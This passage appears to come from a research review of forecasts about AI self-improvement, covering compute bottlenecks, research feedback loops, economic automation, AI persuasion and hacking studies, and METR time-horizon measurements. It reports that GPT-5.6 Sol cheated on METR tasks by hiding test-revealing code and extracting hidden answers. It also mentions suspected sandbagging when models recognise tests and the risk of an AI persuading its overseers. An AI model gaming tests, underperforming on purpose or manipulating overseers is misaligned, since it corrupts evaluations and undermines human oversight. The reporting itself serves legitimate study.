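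Neither estimate is solid. Adding the size of training runs to the first regression lowered σ from 2.58 to about zero, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right measure. The first estimate also fell to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10, when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently. They describe their checks as giving similar results, but their theory's conclusion depends on whether σ is above or below 1, and this check put the estimate below 1.

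The second estimate has a worse data problem. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This fixes by assumption the number of near-frontier experiments, which is what the second calculation is about. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate by Epoch AI that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't matter if the true one had stayed constant, but nobody has shown that it did. The failure of the first regression is some evidence that the scale of experiments matters, but it doesn't establish that σ is below 1.

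### How strong the loop is

Cunningham and colleagues avoid having to know σ by asking how strong the loop is at present. Better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models make research more productive, and more productive research finds better algorithms. The acceleration is self-sustaining if it would continue without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. Whether it would depends on three quantities:

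1. The return to research is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1, because both have roughly tripled each year.
2. The second quantity is how much research effort rises when models become more capable. They have almost no direct evidence for it.
3. The third is how much more capable models become when algorithms become more efficient. It is about 6.5 on a scale based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where a tripling of efficiency adds about 7 points.

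The loop sustains itself if the product of the three quantities exceeds 1. The second must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means one extra index point, the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, has to make research about 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues compare this with experience since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift in 2026, which works out to 9% a point (4^(1/16) = 1.09). That is below 15%, even though Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's figure is very likely too high.

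At the recent pace of about 15 index points a year, meeting the threshold of 15% a point would require research to become roughly eight times more productive every year. The AI Futures Project's estimates imply that coding uplift will grow a little more than threefold during 2027. On these numbers, even under that forecast, progress would keep accelerating only if the supply of compute also grew.

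However, the conclusion is sensitive to its inputs. The tripling of algorithmic efficiency comes from a 2024 study of how models learn from their initial training data. Cunningham and colleagues also list a 2026 estimate of tenfold yearly progress that includes later stages of training. Using that figure and keeping the other inputs the same would raise the return to research from 1 to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%, so the observed 9% would be enough. On the other hand, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months, so research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year. If algorithmic progress has not sped up to match, the return is below 1 and the threshold is higher.

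The 9% is also an average, and the effect of each point is probably increasing. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If one of the two doublings in the fourfold gain came in the last four of the 16 points, the recent rate would be 2^(1/4) = 1.19, or 19% a point, and the loop would already have passed the threshold. In a note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They do not find the evidence for any of the bottlenecks overwhelming, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

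*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a related model to show that a loop can cross the threshold and start amplifying itself before progress noticeably speeds up. Steady progress today is therefore only weak evidence that the loop will stay below the threshold.

### Why an acceleration might fade

Even a loop that passes the threshold might not stay above it. AI helps more with some parts of model training than with others, especially where a computer can easily check the result. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system that needs two processes, only one of which AI improves. If both start out costing the same and AI makes one ten times cheaper, the total cost falls from 2 to 1.1, a gain of 1.8 times. However much AI improves that process, the gain can't exceed 2 times. They expect this to produce "growth spurts", periods of faster progress that stall unless AI also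 begins to improve the other process. Some processes also have little room for improvement. If a piece of software already uses half of a chip's capacity, nobody can make it more than twice as efficient.

METR saw diminishing returns of this kind when it asked AI agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that many programmers had already worked on. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars, while people kept finding gains at a cost of roughly $2,500 for each 1%. The agents' results came from a single run, so the exact plateau is unreliable. Still, the pattern may explain why speed-ups such as the 52-fold one in Anthropic's test don't speed up research by the same factor.

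A shortage of high-quality data might also hold back AI's abilities, a concern for which Cunningham and colleagues cite, among other sources, an essay by Ege Erdil, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Mechanize. AI may be able to relieve some of that shortage by building practice tasks for training new models. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts more general friction, in which adding compute and agents to a problem brings more and more loss and repetition.

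### Naam's estimate of the shortfall

Naam thinks the loop would have to be "roughly 5–10× stronger" to sustain itself, a much larger gap than that between 9% and 15%. His chart of the loop's strength refers to Cunningham and colleagues' model, which can give a gap of that size if labour counts as only one part of research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour therefore has a weight of one third in research effort, and the elasticity of substitution is 1, a fourfold uplift in labour raises research effort only 4^(1/3) = 1.6 times. Spread over 16 index points, that makes the loop about five times too weak. A twofold uplift, the top of the range that technical workers reported in a METR survey, would make it about ten times too weak. Naam's range is reasonable on these assumptions, but it is subject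 to all the model's uncertainty, including the chance that the effect of each point is rising quickly.

In Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economics blogger Noah Smith gives four other reasons for doubt: AI still automates only short pieces of research, each gain in ability speeds up research less than the one before, faster progress takes exponentially more money and compute, and there was no sign of acceleration when he wrote. Smith also reports an economic analysis by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who accept that progress has accelerated but find that each further step has cost more.

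Naam's September 2026 point about the lack of acceleration has held up worst. According to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, METR has since found that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. Sceptics reply that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing even faster. The point about short pieces of research has held up better. Naam estimated in November, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

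A laboratory could still try to compensate by running millions of agents side by side. Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that more agents mainly get through existing problems faster, while their gains on harder problems shrink quickly and may stop. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated the losses from poor coordination and found that ten times as many agents achieve what a single agent would with three to five times as much computation (reported in Clark 2026, *Import AI 475*). If that ratio held at every scale, a million agents would be worth between about 700 and 16,000 times the computation of one. Ord thinks this raises the chance of an intelligence explosion, because he had hoped the losses would be larger. But agents run on the same chips that experiments need, so a company with a fixed supply must give up some experiments to run more agents.

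Time may be a limit too. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Ord shows that growth can run away towards infinity only if the time each cycle of the loop takes shrinks rapidly towards zero. That can't happen if every new generation requires a training run of several weeks, though progress could still be faster than exponential for a while.

### Replies

One reply is that researchers can learn from smaller experiments. If they could predict how a method will work at full scale from a test one-thousandth the size, the same chips would support a thousand times as many tests. Whitfill and Wu include this in their model and point out that a fixed advantage does not change the conditions for an explosion. It raises the limit on the speed-up once, and AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small tests to remove that limit. Yet even a fixed improvement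 could transform the field if it let the research effort grow to a hundred times its present size before leveling off.

AI might also choose experiments better. If one experiment in twenty leads to anything useful, a system that could recognise it in advance would need only a twentieth of the compute. Better thinking would then substitute for compute, which is a good reason to doubt that σ is zero. But the gain ends once few experiments are wasted, and achieving it requires predicting results in areas where nobody has run the tests before.

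A third possibility is to use compute more efficiently. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed both for experiments and for training the leading models. If companies respond by training still larger models, the number of near-frontier experiments they can run stays the same. If they stopped scaling up, they could use the saved compute for more experiments. But many past improvements worked mainly at large scale. A 2025 study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, found algorithmic progress of about 2.5 times a year at the largest scales and only 1.5 times at small ones. Such improvements do little for a company whose training runs have stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies may have found these methods because they were scaling up, and would look for different ones if compute were fixed. Academic laboratories, which have few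 chips, already look for such alternatives to some extent.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Smith quotes, compares AI research with mathematics, where AI went from failing at simple sums to solving famous open problems in about three years. He expects each automated researcher to do about 50 times as much work in a week as a human. Proponents of the compute argument already accept that AI will multiply research labour. The comparison with mathematics answers their argument only if automated researchers can check most of their ideas with little compute. Checking a formal proof takes little compute, but testing an idea about training may take a large training run.

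### What this view predicts

If compute and experiments are the limit, measures of automation should keep rising through 2027 while the pace of progress changes little. Agents might write almost all the code and run most of the experiments, and researchers might report that AI makes them five or ten times as productive, without algorithmic efficiency improving any faster. A temporary acceleration would also fit this view, since AI would first use up the improvements that are easiest to find, so a single year of faster progress would be hard to count as a refutation. It would be very hard to reconcile the view with an acceleration that lasted through several generations of models at a company whose compute for experiments and training had stopped growing.

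The view also predicts that compute will become more valuable relative to labour. As AI makes research labour cheaper, a σ below 1 implies that labour's share of research spending will fall and more of the money will go to experiments. A σ above 1 implies that a growing share will go to agents. OpenAI's hundredfold increase in the agents' share is only weak evidence for substitution. A share can't exceed 100%, so it must have started at 1% or less, and almost any theory would predict growth from so low a start. A more informative test will be whether the share levels off while agents keep improving.

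Cunningham and colleagues propose a direct test in which companies randomly assign teams different amounts of labour and experiment compute. As a much cheaper substitute, they suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Managers who are short of compute should expect little from more researchers and a good deal from more compute. If they began to prefer more researchers or agents, even without more compute for experiments, the case for a compute bottleneck would be much weaker.

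## The case that other abilities or wide economic use come first

Some critics accept that AI may transform the world but doubt that this will start with AI research. One group expects AI to gain influence by taking over ordinary work across the economy. Another worries that AI will become dangerously good at persuasion or hacking while people still run AI research.

### Why ordinary work might matter more than research

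Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) that automating everything else would create more economic value than automating R&D. They were answering industry leaders such as Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, who present scientific research as the main way AI will benefit people. Erdil and Barnett agree that automating R&D would be very valuable, probably adding at least a few percentage points to yearly growth.

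Erdil and Barnett start with how much R&D has contributed to past productivity growth. Between 1988 and 2022, US output per hour of work grew by about 1.9% a year. Private R&D contributed about 0.2 percentage points of that, and they add about the same for public R&D, so all R&D accounts for roughly a fifth of the growth. About half came from capital deepening (giving each worker more equipment and buildings). Much of the rest came from better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge.

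Erdil and Barnett also compare elasticities, which measure the percentage rise in output when an input rises by 1%. The elasticity for labour as a whole is about 0.6. They put this at around five times the elasticity for R&D, which would therefore be about 0.12. Doubling the economy's labour would then raise output by 52% (2^0.6 = 1.52), while doubling its R&D would raise output by only 9% (2^0.12 = 1.09). They also try a much higher R&D elasticity of 0.3, which assumes that research causes all the output growth that extra labour and capital don't explain. Doubling R&D would then raise output by 23%, still less than half the gain from doubling labour.

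These calculations compare equal increases, but AI might increase research labour far more than other labour. If it multiplied research labour a hundredfold and only doubled other labour, the first change would raise output by 74% (100^0.12 = 1.74) and the second by 52%. People who expect laboratories to run millions of automated researchers are predicting such an imbalance. But economists estimate elasticities from much smaller changes, so neither result is reliable at this scale.

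The argument about value also does not refute the claim about order, because AI could master a less valuable skill first. On order, Erdil and Barnett argue that research jobs require many abilities besides reasoning. They took a US government list of 14 tasks for medical scientists and judged that abstract reasoning alone would be enough for six of them, including only one of the five most important. The other eight involve handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples or directing long studies. By the time AI could do all of this, they argue, it could also do most ordinary jobs, and companies would already have automated many of them.

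This is a good argument against the idea that AI will automate science in general first. It is weaker against the order claim, which concerns AI research, because AI researchers do almost all their work on computers. Erdil and Barnett could reply that even computer work requires coordinating with colleagues and staying coherent over long projects. An AI that could do those things could also do much ordinary office work, so the two kinds of automation might arrive together. Erdil and Barnett also expect a shortage of experiments to limit AI research. They calculate that a software-only explosion would end before efficiency had risen tenfold if labour and experiments substitute for each other no more easily than labour and capital do in US manufacturing, where one estimate of the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.7.

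Erdil and Barnett predicted that AI companies would find it more profitable to automate everyday work than to build narrow research assistants. OpenAI's marketing fits this prediction but is weak evidence for it. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's November 2026 announcement of its latest models, leads with slides, spreadsheets and documents, and reports that Astra gained 6.2 percentage points over its predecessor on a test of long projects in fields such as consulting and finance. Companies write announcements for customers, and far more customers make slides than train AI models, so OpenAI would probably have written a similar announcement even if AI research skill were going to become superhuman first.

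### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also emphasise the wider economy but expect a much slower transformation. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes between inventing a method, building useful products with it and getting people to adopt them. Adoption may take decades because organisations, laws and habits change slowly. Factories, for example, gained little from electricity until their owners redesigned buildings and working practices around it. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the important property of an AI system is its power to change its surroundings, which depends on what people let it do as well as on its intelligence.

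Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Epoch about speed. Erdil and Barnett expect wave after wave of disruptive automation, with economic growth eventually perhaps ten times faster than today or more. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about adoption, research could still be automated before most ordinary work, because AI companies adopt their own tools within days and do not have to persuade a hospital or a bank to reorganise. Slow adoption is therefore a better argument against the claim that AI research skill will drive everything else than against the claim that it will become superhuman first. It suggests that even a superhuman AI researcher would take a long time to change life outside the laboratory.

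### Signs in the economy

If wide use comes first, it should be visible in economic statistics. The economist William Nordhaus proposed six signs of an "economic singularity", a point after which improvements in AI and computing make growth accelerate rapidly. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* introduces a Takeoff Tracker that follows three of his signs and nine other measures for the United States. In June 2026 the lab saw no decisive evidence of a takeoff.

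| Rating in June 2026 | Measures |
|---|---|
| Strong evidence | Capital's share of income; software and R&D as a share of business assets |
| Mild evidence | Computing and communications equipment as a share of all equipment; software as a share of software and R&D; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, labour productivity, total factor productivity and energy use; real interest rates; two measures of capital's contribution along supply chains |
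| Contradictory evidence | None |

The lab fits a trend to each measure up to 2019, then simulates what would have happened afterwards if the trend had stayed flat from 2010. An actual value at or above the 95th percentile of the simulations counts as strong evidence, one between the 80th and the 95th as mild, and one at or below the 20th as contradictory. Because the comparison is with a flat line, a measure that keeps rising as it did before 2019 can be rated strong. The lab describes both of the measures rated strong as continuing their historical upward trends. They may indicate a long shift from labour to capital, but they are weak evidence that recent AI caused it.

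Some high ratings would also occur by chance. If all twelve measures had stayed near their 2010 levels and varied independently, about 2.4 would still land in the top fifth of the simulations and as many in the bottom fifth. In fact, five landed in the top fifth and none in the bottom fifth. That is some evidence for takeoff, but less than it seems, because several of the measures overlap.

Output and productivity matter more to Epoch's argument, and both looked ordinary. The official figures may be slightly too low. Epoch AI calculated in August 2026 that they understate US growth by about 0.3 percentage points, because they miss value created by companies that design chips and have them made elsewhere, especially Nvidia. That value comes from selling chips, so it isn't evidence that AI is replacing ordinary labour.

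The US Census Bureau measures AI use more directly by asking firms whether they use it. Its survey can show how widely AI has spread well before there is any effect on national output. But a firm that drafts emails with a chatbot counts the same as one that has automated half its work, so the share of firms using AI could rise steeply with little automation. A rise in adoption would support Epoch's ordering only if labour needs also fell in many industries.

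### Persuasion

Persuasion is the best-measured ability that might have become superhuman before research skill. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments on persuasion with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The team came mostly from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems.

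In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. Each then had a text conversation, typically about 14 minutes long, with a randomly assigned AI or human persuader and rated the proposal again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Forty-three of them returned after two four-hour sessions with a tool that showed what the AI would have said in their place.

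| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion they caused (points) | AI's advantage over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

No individual persuader beat the AI average by more than chance would explain. In the fourth experiment, canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for Save the Children asked participants to give the charity part of a £1 bonus. They raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence.

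The AI's advantage came from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and began within a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI's replies to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Persuasion rose with the number of factual claims in a conversation, whether or not they were accurate. The chat software may have widened the gap, because human persuaders could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply.

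Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations was undetectable after four and a half months. The participants had also chosen to take part in paid studies, and they talked to strangers. An AI may not do as well against a friend or a doctor whom the listener already trusts.

Hackenburg and colleagues describe how skill at persuasion could bring power without automated research. Campaigns and governments with the best systems could beat rivals who have better arguments, and the companies that build those systems could decide which positions their models argue for. An AI with aims of its own might also persuade the people who are supposed to check it. But each route depends on people paying attention, and they rarely listen to a stranger for as long as 14 minutes.

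The results are also some evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier prediction that AI would not do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The results don't refute it, because giving a few pence to charity or changing one's mind about a policy need not be against anyone's interests.

### Hacking and OpenAI's risk levels

OpenAI's safety ratings show roughly when its models gained hacking and AI research abilities. The company tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). A model rated High could make existing routes to severe harm worse, and one rated Critical could open new ones. OpenAI moved persuasion outside the framework in the same update, so the ratings can't show whether persuasion came before research.

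OpenAI's models reached the company's top rating, Critical, in cybersecurity first. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, High for cybersecurity. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, named GPT-6 Astra the company's first model to reach Critical. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a lighter model, GPT-6.2 Sol, in November. thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's system card as rating both models Critical for cybersecurity but only Astra High for self-improvement. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI had released to the public with a High rating for self-improvement. An unreleased model may have qualified earlier, so OpenAI's models may not have gained these skills in the order of their release.

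GPT-6.2 Sol shows that a model can nearly match another at hacking but be well behind it in research skill. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports an OpenAI test based on recent flaws in Chrome and the software that runs its web code. Sol managed to run code of its choice in 50.5% of attempts, compared with 53.5% for Astra. But on a test of speeding up the training of a small language model, Sol cut the training time by about 15% and Astra by about 43%, according to therandomarchivist in *2027*, a personal newsletter that reports figures from the card.

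But OpenAI defines High and Critical separately for each skill, so the levels are not comparable across skills. It rates a model Critical for cybersecurity if the model can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of all severities in many well-defended, critical real-world systems. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. For self-improvement, the 2025 framework sets High at roughly the help each OpenAI researcher would get from a very good mid-career research engineer, and Critical at fully automated AI research. A laboratory that had fully automated AI research could presumably soon build a model that excels at hacking, if it did not already have one. The definitions therefore make cybersecurity likely to reach Critical first under almost any forecast.

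A model rated Critical still can't break into everything. The security firm Irregular found that GPT-6.2 Astra could discover and exploit unknown flaws in widely used systems, including one that exposed private data on a popular mobile operating system. But no model Irregular tested could break into a fully protected target, and none solved its 15 hardest challenges, Infobae reports. OpenAI also tightened the limits on what the new models will do, which made them less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work, so a user of the public version has much less power than the rating suggests.

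The self-improvement rating is also limited evidence of research skill, because someone else chose the goal in each of the five tests behind it. In the tests, which thezvi lists, a model has to find out why an experiment failed, write faster code for a chip, shorten a training run, improve a trained model on a fixed budget, or do well in a machine-learning competition. Test scores may also be too low if a model holds back when it recognises a test, which thezvi suspects happened in some of the biology evaluations.

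### Whether these cases refute the order claim

Read literally, the claim that AI research skill will become superhuman first already looks doubtful, because AI is better than expert humans at persuading strangers by text, while people still direct AI research. Much of the expected benefit from automated researchers also comes from working faster and in larger numbers than people can, so defenders of the claim would weaken their own case if they dismissed AI's lead in persuasion as a mere advantage in speed and volume.

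A better reply is that AI has also beaten skilled people on narrow research tasks. In Anthropic's test of speeding up training code, for example, Claude achieved a far greater speedup than a person does in a working day. Comparing a narrow test of persuasion with the whole job of an AI researcher is bound to make persuasion seem to come first. It would be fairer to compare persuading someone in one conversation with speeding up one program, or running a political campaign with running a research programme. AI has passed experts in both of the narrow tasks, and the study of conversations doesn't show that it can run a campaign.

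Hacking is a more serious counterexample than persuasion because it needs no willing audience. A system that can break into well-defended computers without help has usable power as soon as someone gives it the tools and access. But people who expected research to come first also had reason to expect strong hackers, because hacking, like research code, is quick to practise and easy to score. This weakens the evidence against their forecast. Suppose GPT-6 Astra's rating had a probability of 0.6 under their forecast and 0.9 under the view that another dangerous skill comes first. If these were the only two views, the likelihood ratio of 0.6 / 0.9 = 0.67 would lower the research-first forecast from 50% to 40%. These numbers are illustrative, but the shift would be small for most reasonable values.

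Even if AI became superhuman at hacking first, AI research could still accelerate itself and then improve AI's skill at biology or business strategy. But people preparing for danger would have less time, because the first dangerous skill would arrive without needing automated research first. For the claim that AI research skill comes first to be testable, its supporters need to specify which skills count and how broad a success they require.

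### What each ordering predicts

| Indicator | If wide economic use comes first | If another dangerous skill comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizons | Ordinary office tasks keep up with coding and research | Hacking or another dangerous skill stays ahead of research |
| Work done by internal agents | Agents replace many ordinary workers before they can run research alone | People still direct research when the other skill matures |
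| Compute | Most of it serves customers doing ordinary work | No clear prediction |
| Hiring | Job losses spread across many industries before research jobs go | No clear prediction |
| Output per researcher and algorithmic progress | Both speed up sharply only after wide automation | Any sharp speed-up comes after the other skill matures |
| Firms' use of AI and economic growth | Both rise strongly before AI can do all research | No clear prediction |
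| Risk ratings | No clear prediction | Another category reaches its top level while self-improvement is below its own |

Time horizons compare hacking with research better than risk ratings do, since they measure both in hours of skilled human work. The economic rows are most useful for testing Epoch's view, because Erdil and Barnett predicted a specific order. They expect several waves of automation that most people notice and that disrupt labour markets before AI produces explosive technological progress. Narayanan and Kapoor's view implies slower change in every economic row, so weak growth in 2027 would be evidence against Epoch's ordering but not against their view.

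METR found that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as before, while US productivity growth looked ordinary in June. This already fits Epoch's sequence rather badly, though a doubling at one company is far from explosive progress. If Anthropic's pace doubled again while employment and productivity elsewhere stayed on their old trends, Erdil and Barnett's sequence would be hard to defend.

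## Task time horizons compared across domains

Comparing AI's progress in research, hacking and persuasion requires a common unit, and the best candidate so far is the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that it completes at a stated success rate. If AI could do month-long research projects but only hour-long hacking tasks, the claim that it is further along in research would look strong. However, most of the measurements are of software tasks, and there is much less data on other domains.

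### How METR computes a horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. For most tasks, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to complete them as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which is less sensitive to one very slow person than an ordinary average. For tasks without reliable timings, METR uses experts' estimates or the time people took when checking the task.

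The model then makes six separate attempts at each task, and a program scores the results. METR looks for cheating both automatically and by hand, and reviewers correct the scores. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that turns task length into a probability of success. If t is the length of a task and h is the model's 50% horizon, the curve is

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(β × log₂(t/h))).

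For a task exactly as long as the horizon, log₂(t/h) is 0 and the probability of success is 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. Each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by e^β, so success falls faster when the slope β is larger. On METR's original tasks, β averaged about 0.6, which multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8 per doubling. With that slope, a model with a two-hour horizon would succeed on 65% of one-hour tasks, 35% of four-hour tasks and 14% of 16-hour tasks.

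At the 80% horizon, the odds of failure are 1 to 4. Solving e^(0.6 × log₂(t/h)) = 1/4, where t is the 80% horizon and h is the 50% horizon, gives log₂(t/h) = −2.3, so the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% one. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) puts its 80% horizon at 25 minutes. Extrapolating the same curve puts the 99% horizon at about 1/200 of the 50% one, so a model with a 16-hour 50% horizon would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about five minutes. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks would distort the result.

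A model can reliably complete some tasks at its 50% horizon and reliably fail others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who knew which tasks were which could already rely on the model for the first group. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works, and models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

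### The 2025 comparison

The method only makes sense if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found this to be true for software and reasoning tasks. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* extended the comparison to nine existing benchmarks, mostly by reanalysing published scores.

METR had a result for every task in its own suite, but many benchmarks publish only one percentage per model. Where a benchmark also gave separate scores for its easy, medium and hard questions, METR fitted h and β to those scores. Where there was only a total, METR assumed that β was 0.6 and found the horizon at which the curve would predict that total. On METR's own suite, this shortcut usually came within 25% of the full method's estimate and always within a factor of two. It is less reliable when the true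 β is not 0.6 or when a model's horizon is far from the typical task length.

The human times were even rougher. Thomas Kwa of METR timed himself on 28 competition mathematics problems and got 24 right. For coding contests, he used the times he remembered from preparing for job interviews: about 8 minutes for an easy problem, 20 for a medium one and 40 for a hard one. For Tesla's driver-assistance software, METR counted an hour without the driver taking over as success at an hour-long task, and took the data from a website that collects drivers' reports.

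In software, mathematics contests and science questions, the best models had 50% horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen or web pages were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. Tesla's self-driving software improved much more slowly, with a doubling time of about 20 months. METR found no domain where growth was clearly slowing.

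Two benchmarks provided the evidence on computer use. OSWorld shows a model an image of the screen, and the OSWorld paper found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of the failures it examined. The models often planned the right steps and then missed the button, which suggests a weakness that better tools might fix quickly. But models also did badly on WebArena, which gives them the structure of a web page as text, so inaccurate clicking can't be the whole explanation.

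METR could not calculate a sensible horizon for video. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that trend continued, its success rate would fall to 50% only on videos more than 1,000 minutes long. A question about a long film may depend on a few moments in it, so the film's length is a poor measure of the question's difficulty. METR also found that the price of a freelance programming job did not predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it. Time horizons may not suit persuasion and strategy either, because nobody has shown that tasks in those domains get harder for AI in proportion to how long they take people.

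The levels in this comparison are out of date because much stronger models have come out. A 50-fold gap is 5.6 doublings, or just under two years if horizons double every four months. If computer use started at two minutes in March 2025, the date of METR's reading for it, and kept doubling at that rate, it would have reached about 75 minutes by December 2026, close to where software was when METR made the comparison. Software would still be 50 times ahead if it had grown at the same rate. These estimates assume constant growth, and rapid progress on mouse clicks alone could have closed much of the gap.

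AI can master even closely related skills decades apart. METR gives the example of games, where computers became superhuman at chess in 1997, at Go in 2016 and at poker between 2017 and 2019. Few people would have predicted those gaps from how long people take to play each game.

### Readings since then

In January 2026 METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. Since 2019, the 50% horizon had doubled every 196 days. The doubling time was 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024, which suggests an acceleration, though the shortest period also has the fewest models. A month later, the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was estimated at about 12 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought this was much too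 low (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). She did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, because the suite had very few tasks that the best models could not do.

In May, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Reliability was a bigger problem in June, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

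| Model | 50% horizon | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 16 hours or more | Beyond the reliable range |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating attempts discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
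| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The first two rows are METR's January estimates, made before it corrected a statistical mistake in March. GPT-5's 3.6 hours is longer than its 2 hours 17 minutes on the older suite because the tasks had changed.

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it did not regard any of the three values for GPT-5.6 Sol as robust. The highest is 24 times the lowest, a gap of 4.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress even at the fastest rate METR has reported. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond its rivals, and it did not think the model could fully automate AI research.

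*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, presents METR's latest evidence on public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and others that are more open-ended. Some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

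METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 in September on five tasks. One was a contest to speed up the training of a small language model, which resembles the work at which AI has improved fastest. Another was a set of conceptual arguments, which require judgement that a program cannot easily score.

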